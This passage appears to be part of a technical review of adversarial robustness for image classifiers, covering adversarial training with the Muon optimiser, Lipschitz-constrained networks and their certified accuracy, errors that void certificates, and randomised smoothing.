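| E-MNIST, 20 steps, 0.3 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 35.6 | 42.2 |

At a budget of 0.1, adding projection to adversarial training gained 0.3 points or less, which is within the variation between runs. At a budget of 0.3, it gained 6.6 points on E-MNIST. A constraint may help most when an attack is larger than the ones used in training. But projection seems to have weakened the 20-step attack in the earlier tests, so part of the gain could be gradient masking.

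Results for other methods are also mixed. Parseval training made adversarially trained CIFAR networks more robust to small perturbations but less robust to the largest ones. Kanai and colleagues' bounded score function raised or lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by about one percentage point.

The gains may be this small because adversarial training already penalises the network whenever a permitted change to the input raises the loss, which reduces sensitivity in the directions that attacks use. A limit on the spectral norm treats every direction alike, so it may remove flexibility without preventing many more errors.

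### Adversarial training with Muon

Muon makes every update close to orthogonal and, together with weight decay, limits the size of each weight matrix. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps adversarial training. They compared Muon with AdamW and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice.

They trained and tested the networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of at most 8/255 in maximum norm, and generated the adversarial examples for training with ten steps of self-tuning projected gradient descent. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack, as percentages from the best checkpoint of each run. The two wide networks have 48 and 193 million parameters, and the two vision transformers have 86 and 303 million.

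| Network | SGD | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 78.60 / 45.81 | 78.04 / 43.86 | 65.18 / 39.64 |
| Wide network, 48 million | 80.02 / 44.11 | 83.16 / 46.71 | 69.92 / 42.47 |
| Wide network, 193 million | 75.98 / 41.12 | 82.13 / 46.58 | 73.37 / 42.59 |
| Vision transformer, 86 million | 64.65 / 30.97 | 60.66 / 30.36 | 17.93 / 12.12 |
| Vision transformer, 303 million | 70.15 / 34.26 | 60.42 / 31.79 | 16.98 / 12.85 |

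Muon did better than AdamW on every network. It beat SGD on the wide networks, by 2.6 and 5.5 points of accuracy under attack, but not on the small residual network or the transformers. The transformers trained with AdamW barely learned to classify clean images, so we can infer little about robustness in particular from their low accuracy under attack.

SGD also did best on ImageNet. Yan and colleagues trained a 50-layer network against two kinds of attack and tested it on 2,000 images. Accuracy under the maximum-norm attack was 22.2% with SGD, 19.0% with Muon and 7.6% with AdamW. They caution that Muon may need more careful tuning at this scale.

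The ranking also depends on when training stops. Adversarially trained networks often lose robustness late in training, which is called robust overfitting. On PreActResNet-18, robust accuracy with SGD fell from 45.81% at the best checkpoint to 41.73% at the end, while with Muon it fell only from 43.86% to 43.68%. Muon's drop was much larger on the smaller transformer, from 30.36% to 19.93%. Yan and colleagues recommend stopping early and acknowledge that how they chose the best checkpoint may bias the results. They report one figure per setting, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

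#### Does the limit on the weights explain the results?

The limit that Muon imposes here is far too loose to explain robustness. The limit on each matrix's spectral norm is one divided by the weight decay of 0.0005, or 2,000. Yan and colleagues put it at about 2,200 to allow for errors in Muon's approximation. Across 18 layers, a limit of 2,000 gives a product bound of about 10⁵⁹. Yan and colleagues also say that their robustness theorem is not a usable guarantee.

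The weights never came near this limit. Yan and colleagues measured the norms in three networks trained with each of the three optimisers, and the largest values ranged from about 1 to 55. A matrix's norm could approach 2,000 only if nearly all its updates pushed in the same direction, and most of them presumably cancelled out.

The measured norms don't explain the ranking either. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW produced the smallest spectral norms but the lowest robustness. Yan and colleagues suggest that the balance between singular values matters more. In their experiments, the condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) stayed around 5 with SGD and Muon but rose to around 50 with AdamW. This is only a correlation across three optimisers, which differ in many other ways.

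The study therefore shows that the choice of optimiser affects adversarial training, but it doesn't test whether a tight constraint on the weights would help. Testing that would require combining adversarial training with a limit close to 1, for example with the spectral soft cap.

#### How strong were the attacks?

Yan and colleagues tested their networks more thoroughly than most of the other studies here did. The smaller wide network trained with Muon had 49.41% accuracy under 100 steps of projected gradient descent and 48.80% under a 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack. They also report 46.71% under AutoAttack.

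That last figure needs some caution because it is identical to the one they report for self-tuning projected gradient descent. The same is true for SGD and AdamW. AutoAttack combines that method with three other attacks, so the figures could match only if the others fooled the network on no additional images out of the 10,000 tested, which is unlikely for all three networks. One set of figures was probably copied from the other. Since 46.71% is well below the results of both 100-step attacks, it looks more like a genuine AutoAttack result than the result of ten steps with one loss.

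Muon changes only how the network is trained, and the finished classifier has no random or non-differentiable parts, so Yan and colleagues argue that testing it doesn't require a specially adapted attack. Their argument is reasonable and also applies to networks with projected weights, although small scores can still make an attack that uses the log-loss less effective.

They also tried transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples for one network and uses them on another. The examples were made for a PreActResNet-18 trained without defences. Against these attacks, the smaller wide network kept 79.8% accuracy with Muon, 76.4% with SGD and 66.6% with AdamW. Each figure is only 3 to 4 points below the network's accuracy on clean images with the same optimizer, so the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy.

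Robustness in one norm often failed to carry over to another. The same Muon network, trained against maximum-norm attacks, had 4.88% accuracy when the attacker could change the pixel values by a total of up to 12. Training on both kinds of attack raised the share of images classified correctly under both to 37.89%, compared with 37.74% for SGD. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which adjusts the weights so that the loss is also low for nearby weights, reached 40.64% but needed two gradient calculations per update.

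### How far constraints alone get

The next table compares constraints alone with adversarial training alone, using the same attack and budget within each row. The first row gives the best result that Chiron and colleagues obtained by limiting the Lipschitz constant. The second covers the bounded score function of Kanai and colleagues, which constrains outputs instead of weights. The third covers projected polynomial networks, and the last covers Parseval training.

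| Data, attack and budget | Constraint alone | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, Euclidean 0.5 | 53.0% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack, 8/255 | 31.7% | 54.5% |
| E-MNIST, 20 steps, 0.1 | 37.9% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, one step, signal-to-noise ratio 33 | 69.1% | 84.9% |

Adversarial training is ahead by 9 to 31 points. The gap is smallest in the only row that uses AutoAttack, where the constrained network was designed to give large provable margins. The true gaps in the other rows could be wider or narrower, because a stronger attack would lower both figures by unknown amounts.

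For the methods without proofs, AutoAttack results are mostly missing. Cisse and colleagues and *Laplacian Networks* both tested Parseval training before AutoAttack appeared in 2020. Eustratiadis and colleagues used four other attacks. Zhu and colleagues report that their results held up against further attacks, including a targeted form of self-tuning projected gradient descent, which is similar to one part of AutoAttack. Their main comparisons don't include the full AutoAttack ensemble. Running it on the projected networks would show how much of their 30 to 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.1 remains under a stronger attack.

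## Can a constrained network be guaranteed to resist every attack of a given size?

A constrained network can be guaranteed to resist every attack of a given size for individual inputs and small budgets. If its Lipschitz bound is valid, the margin rule gives a distance around each image within which no attack can change the answer. The largest LipNeXt network that Hu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classifies 81.7% of test images correctly with this guarantee, at a Euclidean budget of 36/255 (about 0.14). Their best figure on ImageNet at the same budget is 41.2%.

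### One image through the certificate

The CIFAR-10 photograph that Brau and colleagues plotted is safe out to a distance of about 0.24 in a network with L = 1. A program calculates this distance by running the image through the network once, subtracting the second-highest score from the highest, and dividing the difference by √2 · L. The difference here must have been about 0.34.

Since 0.24 is more than 36/255, the program certifies the answer at that budget. It can't certify the answer at 72/255, about 0.28, although there may be no adversarial example within that distance.

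The certificate guarantees that no attack up to the certified size can change the network's answer, but that answer may be wrong. If the network confidently classifies a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will still classify the cat as a dog under any such attack.

The subtraction and division take almost no time, and the program computes L only once for the whole network. In *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) certified the validation images of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, in 8 seconds on four GPUs. An earlier method that computes a separate Lipschitz bound around each image took 41 minutes. Most of the computing time goes into training. Araujo and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network took 105 seconds per epoch for 1,000 epochs, or about 29 hours.

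### What voids a certificate

The guarantee holds only if L is at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant of the function the computer actually runs. Small errors can compound across layers. If a program underestimates the norm of each of 28 layers by 1%, the true bound is about 1.32 instead of 1, and the photograph's safe distance falls from 0.24 to 0.18.

Power iteration causes such errors because it approaches the spectral norm from below. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach it from above, such as Gram iteration, which repeatedly squares the matrix WᵀW and takes a root of the result's Frobenius norm. For diag(3, 1), whose spectral norm is 3, the estimate is 3.16 before any multiplication, 3.009 after one, and 3.00006 after two. Stopping early makes the certificate too cautious but never false.

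A single unconstrained step also invalidates the certificate, so Li and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their networks. The bound must cover preprocessing too. Dividing pixel values by 0.25 before they enter the network has a Lipschitz constant of 4, and leaving this step out of the bound makes every certified distance four times too large. Li and colleagues avoided this by using unscaled pixel values between 0 and 1.

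#### An error in a published layer

Araujo and colleagues had to correct their own certificates. Their SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) computes

x − 2WT⁻¹ · ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

where T is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. They prove that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 if T is large enough, meaning that |Wv|² is at most the sum of Tᵢvᵢ² for every vector v. With one weight equal to 1 and no bias, the layer computes x − 2 · ReLU(x), which is −|x|. It therefore has the full slope on both sides of zero, which ordinary ReLU networks cannot have under the same limit.

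The formula for T divides by trained numbers qᵢ. To avoid dividing by zero, the original program added 0.000001 to each divisor, which made T too small. With a single weight, this raises the layer's constant from 1 to 1 + 0.000002/q. The error is negligible if q is near 1, but if q falls to 0.000001 during training, the constant is 3.

Kai Hu reported the problem. After Araujo and colleagues fixed the layer and retrained the networks, the largest network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.8% to 64.8% at a budget of 36/255, and from 27.3% to 20.6% at a budget of 1. Their AutoAttack results had not revealed the error, because accuracy under attack was higher than the invalid certified accuracy at every budget.

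#### Software and rounding errors

The proofs assume that the program implements the mathematics correctly and that its arithmetic is exact, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who wrote and formally verified a certifier and, in the process, found exploitable flaws in the reference program for an earlier method called GloRo. In one demonstration, that program certified 98.42% of handwritten digits as robust at a Euclidean budget of 1.58. If those certificates had been correct, at most 1.58% of the digits could have had adversarial examples within the budget, but an attack found them for a larger share.

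LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. If a program also computed the final scores in this format, the last rounding alone could change a score near 10 by about 0.03. That is nearly a tenth of the photograph's margin of 0.34, and rounding in earlier layers would add more error. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate then depends on the arithmetic throughout the system, not only in the certification step.

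### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table shows clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255, both in percent. "Extra data" means that images generated by a diffusion model were added to the training set. The BCOP figures come from Li and colleagues, the corrected SLL figures from Araujo and colleagues, and the rest from Hu and colleagues, who took some of them from other papers.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Extra data | Clean | Certified |
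|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | 2019 | 2.5 million | No | 72.2 | 58.3 |
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 million | No | 74.6 | 61.4 |
| SLL | 2023 | 236 million | No | 73.3 | 64.8 |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83 million | No | 81.0 | 69.8 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| BRONet layers | 2025 | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 |
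| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |

Certified accuracy rose by 23 points in seven years, and clean accuracy rose by 20. The largest LipNeXt network is about as accurate on clean images as the ordinary 18-layer network trained by Chiron and colleagues, which reached 92.95%. The ordinary network was smaller and was trained without generated images, so the comparison is uneven, but it suggests that a tight Lipschitz limit doesn't have to mean low clean accuracy.

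#### Layers

In 2019, Li and colleagues trained the same convolutional network with different ways of limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant to 1. Their orthogonal convolutions gave 72.2% clean and 58.3% certified accuracy, compared with 67.5% and 53.6% for dividing each convolution by its spectral norm. The scaled layers ended training with many singular values near zero, while those of the orthogonal layers stayed at 1. Each training step with orthogonal convolutions took about 3.4 times as long as in an unconstrained network.

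The layers in BRONet are block reflectors. A block reflector reverses the part of its input along certain learned directions and leaves the rest unchanged, so its output has the same length as its input. For example, with the single direction (1, 1), it turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3).

Most of the progress since 2021 must have come from the data, the loss and the rest of the network rather than from the layer. Hu and colleagues list results for seven ways of limiting the layers, all with generated data and between 59 and 83 million parameters, and certified accuracy ranges only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Cayley layers reach 77.7% in this comparison, up from 61.4% in 2021, and SLL layers reach 76.8% with about a third of the parameters of the 2023 network.

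#### Data

Generated images account for a large part of it, raising BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points and that of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 6.0. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. If that trend continues, each further 5-point gain will require twice as much data as the one before.

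#### Loss

Several losses are designed to allocate a limited total margin where it helps most. The EMMA loss, which LipNeXt uses, focuses on the closest rival class for each image instead of requiring the same large margin over every class. BRONet's loss gives less weight to images whose margins are already more than large enough, so training can focus on the others.

The margin demanded in training also affects which attack budgets benefit. Araujo and colleagues doubled the offset, the amount subtracted from the correct class's score during training, from 1.41 to 2.83. This lowered the largest network's clean accuracy from 75.3% to 71.6% and its certified accuracy at a budget of 36/255 from 65.7% to 64.6%, but raised its certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 16.3% to 29.6%. These runs used the faulty layer, so the exact certified figures are unreliable, but the direction of the trade-off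 makes sense.

Comparisons at a single budget can therefore mislead. AOL, a 2022 network with a clean accuracy of only 71.6%, has 64.0% certified accuracy at 36/255, well below LipNeXt. At 108/255, AOL has 49.0%, higher than the 45.9% of the smallest LipNeXt network and the 43.3% of the 256-million-parameter one, both trained without generated data.

#### Capacity

Larger networks help, but on small datasets they eventually need more data. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters without generated images raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy by 2 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell, which they attribute to robust overfitting. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 2.5 points at 36/255, though by only 0.6 at 72/255.

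### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Lipschitz-constrained networks used to do poorly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger images. This table from Hu and colleagues also uses a budget of 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Extra data | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
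| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |

Without generated images, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 2.7 points higher than BRONet's, but it had about 12 times as many parameters. Adding generated images alone raised BRONet's certified accuracy by slightly more than that. The table includes no LipNeXt network of BRONet's size, so it doesn't show how much of LipNeXt's gain came from the new design and how much from the larger size.

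Hu and colleagues tested network size on its own, using 400 of the ImageNet classes and an attack budget of 1. At a fixed depth of 32 layers, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Extra depth helped less, with certified accuracy at a fixed width rising from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, then no longer improving.

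### Certificates and attacks on the same networks

The gap between a network's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack shows how much about its true robustness remains unknown. Araujo and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their SLL networks, and the table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the largest one, in percent.

| Euclidean budget | Certified, original | Certified, corrected | AutoAttack, original |
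|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 70.3 |
| 72/255 | 58.4 | 55.7 | 65.4 |
| 108/255 | 51.3 | 47.1 | 60.2 |
| 255/255 | 27.3 | 20.6 | 39.4 |

In the text, they report that AutoAttack accuracy exceeded certified accuracy by up to 4.5, 9.6, 14.1 and 21.7 points at these four budgets. In their main tables, however, the largest differences across the four network sizes are 5.5, 8.7, 11.5 and 14.6 points. Subtracting the certified accuracies of networks trained with the smaller offset of 1.41 gives the figures in the text, so the comparison may have mixed two sets of networks. The corrected paper has no new AutoAttack results. In both sets of figures, the gap widens as the budget grows.

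#### Why the gap widens

The certificate assumes that the margin falls at the fastest permitted rate from the image to the edge of the budget. In practice, the network's output usually changes more slowly than the limit allows, and the winning and losing scores rarely move in opposite directions at the maximum rate. The certified distance is therefore shorter than the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

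Suppose the certified distance is always two-thirds of the true distance. At a budget of 36/255, the certificate then misses the robust images whose certified distance lies between 24/255 and 36/255. At 108/255, it misses those between 72/255 and 108/255, a range three times as wide that will usually contain more images. The gap has to close again at very large budgets, where certified accuracy and accuracy under attack both fall to zero.

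The digit network that Li and colleagues trained is a more extreme case. At a Euclidean budget of 1.58, its certified accuracy was 56.4%, but its accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack was 86.4%. On CIFAR-10, at the much smaller budget of 36/255, the figures for their larger network were 58.3% and 64.1%.

#### What the gap can tell us

A wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack could mean that the bound is loose, the attack is weak, or both, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which. The gap does limit how much an attack result can overstate robustness. A better attack on the CIFAR-10 network of Li and colleagues could lower its accuracy at 36/255 from 64.1% to no less than 58.3%. The digit networks that Mosbach and colleagues trained with logit squeezing had no guaranteed minimum accuracy, and their accuracy collapsed under a stronger attack.

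Brau and colleagues aim to remove the gap with two-class networks whose score has a slope of exactly 1, rather than at most 1, so that the score equals the distance to the class boundary.

### One constraint for the whole network

Checking all the layers together can give a tighter bound than multiplying their separate limits. This approach uses the fact that the slope of an activation such as ReLU always lies between 0 and 1.

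Consider a network with one hidden layer, weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and ReLU in between. An attacker changes the input by u, which changes the inputs of the hidden units by z = W₁u and their outputs by v. Because of the limits on the slope, each unit's output moves in the same direction as its input and no further, so vᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ) is never negative. The program looks for non-negative numbers λᵢ, one per hidden unit, such that

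L²|u|² − |W₂v|² ≥ 2 · Σ λᵢvᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ)

for every possible u and v. The right side can't be negative for changes that really occur, so the output change |W₂v| is at most L|u|, and L is a valid Lipschitz bound. The inequality is equivalent to requiring that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which makes the search for the λᵢ a semidefinite program, a well-studied kind of optimisation problem.

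The gain can be large, although the following example is unusually favourable. For the layers diag(2, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 2) with ReLU between them, the product bound is 4. With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 4, the inequality holds for L = 0.2, the network's true Lipschitz constant.

Training under such a constraint is harder than projecting each matrix separately, because the constraint connects all the matrices. In *Training Robust Neural Networks Using Lipschitz Bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2021) update two copies of the weights in turn. They train one copy to lower the loss, with a penalty for moving away from the other. They then solve a semidefinite program to bring the second copy close to the first while satisfying the constraint. Over many rounds, a running correction based on the remaining difference pushes the two copies together.

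However, this method needs a lot of computation. Even for CIFAR-10 images and a single hidden layer of 1,000 units, the constraint matrix has 4,072 rows, and training requires solving a problem of this size repeatedly. Araujo and colleagues note that the method works for relatively small networks but that existing solvers don't scale to deep learning on large datasets. They instead use a formula to make each layer satisfy a similar condition. This avoids the solver, but the bound for the whole network is again the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

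LiResNet constrains the network as a whole, which takes less computation. It estimates each block's Lipschitz constant by power iteration and penalises the product in the loss, so some blocks can have larger constants if others have smaller ones. With generated data, this kind of penalty gave 78.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 78.3% of block reflectors. Hu and colleagues found that it sometimes overflowed in bfloat16 on ImageNet, so they had to train LiResNet with slower, more precise arithmetic.

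### How far the guarantees reach

All the certified results above use the Euclidean norm, and most use very small budgets. If every value in an image changes by the same amount, a budget of 36/255 allows a change of about 0.65/255 per value on CIFAR-10. It allows only about 0.09/255 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, which contains more values.

Certified accuracy falls quickly at larger budgets. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks on ImageNet for a Euclidean budget of 1. The two-billion-parameter version reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 57.0% and 41.2% for the network trained for a budget of 36/255. If an attack changes every value in the image equally, a budget of 1 allows a change of only about 0.66/255 per value.

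Adversarial training aims to resist much larger changes to an image. Brau and colleagues report that the best such network for CIFAR-10, which used 300 million generated images, keeps about 74% accuracy under attack. The standard test for these networks allows changes of 8/255 per pixel value, which in Euclidean terms is about 12 times as large as a budget of 36/255. Because the budgets differ so much, comparing LipNeXt's proven 81.7% with the measured 74% doesn't show which network is more robust.

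The method also requires a Lipschitz bound for every part of the network. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks, because standard attention has no finite bound.

The margin rule also applies to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Massena and colleagues applied Lipschitz certificates to this task in a 2026 paper. Because all the pixels share one perturbation budget, the guarantee for a whole image can be stronger than the guarantees for its individual pixels. Suppose the network's complete output has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and 100 pixels each have a margin of 0.2. Changing the class of one pixel takes a Euclidean perturbation of at least 0.14, but changing all 100 at once takes at least 1.4.

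For text, Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced Euclidean distance with a version of edit distance. Their certificate gives a number of edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) that cannot change the answer, and computing it also takes only one pass through the network.

### Comparison with randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks that have no Lipschitz limit at all. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most common classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the answer is stable within a Euclidean distance of

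σ/2 · (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂))

where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, this distance is about 0.64.

Brau and colleagues show that this is another form of the margin rule. Averaging over noise smooths out the classifier's abrupt changes, and each class's probability, once transformed by Ψ⁻¹, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ as a function of the image. This bound depends only on the noise, so it holds for any underlying network, including a transformer.

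The program can't compute p₁ and p₂ exactly, so it estimates them from samples. Hu and colleagues report that this takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, which is why most studies tested at most 1,000 images. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, usually kept below 0.1%. Hu and colleagues consider even that too high for security-critical uses, but deterministic certificates can be wrong too, as the errors found in SLL and GloRo show.

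Smoothing had much higher certified accuracy than Lipschitz-constrained convolutional networks when those networks were new. Li and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019 and claimed the best results only among deterministic methods. A constrained network is more practical when answers have to come quickly, because it certifies each one in a single pass. Smoothing suits an existing network that can't be retrained under a constraint, as long as the network classifies noisy images well.
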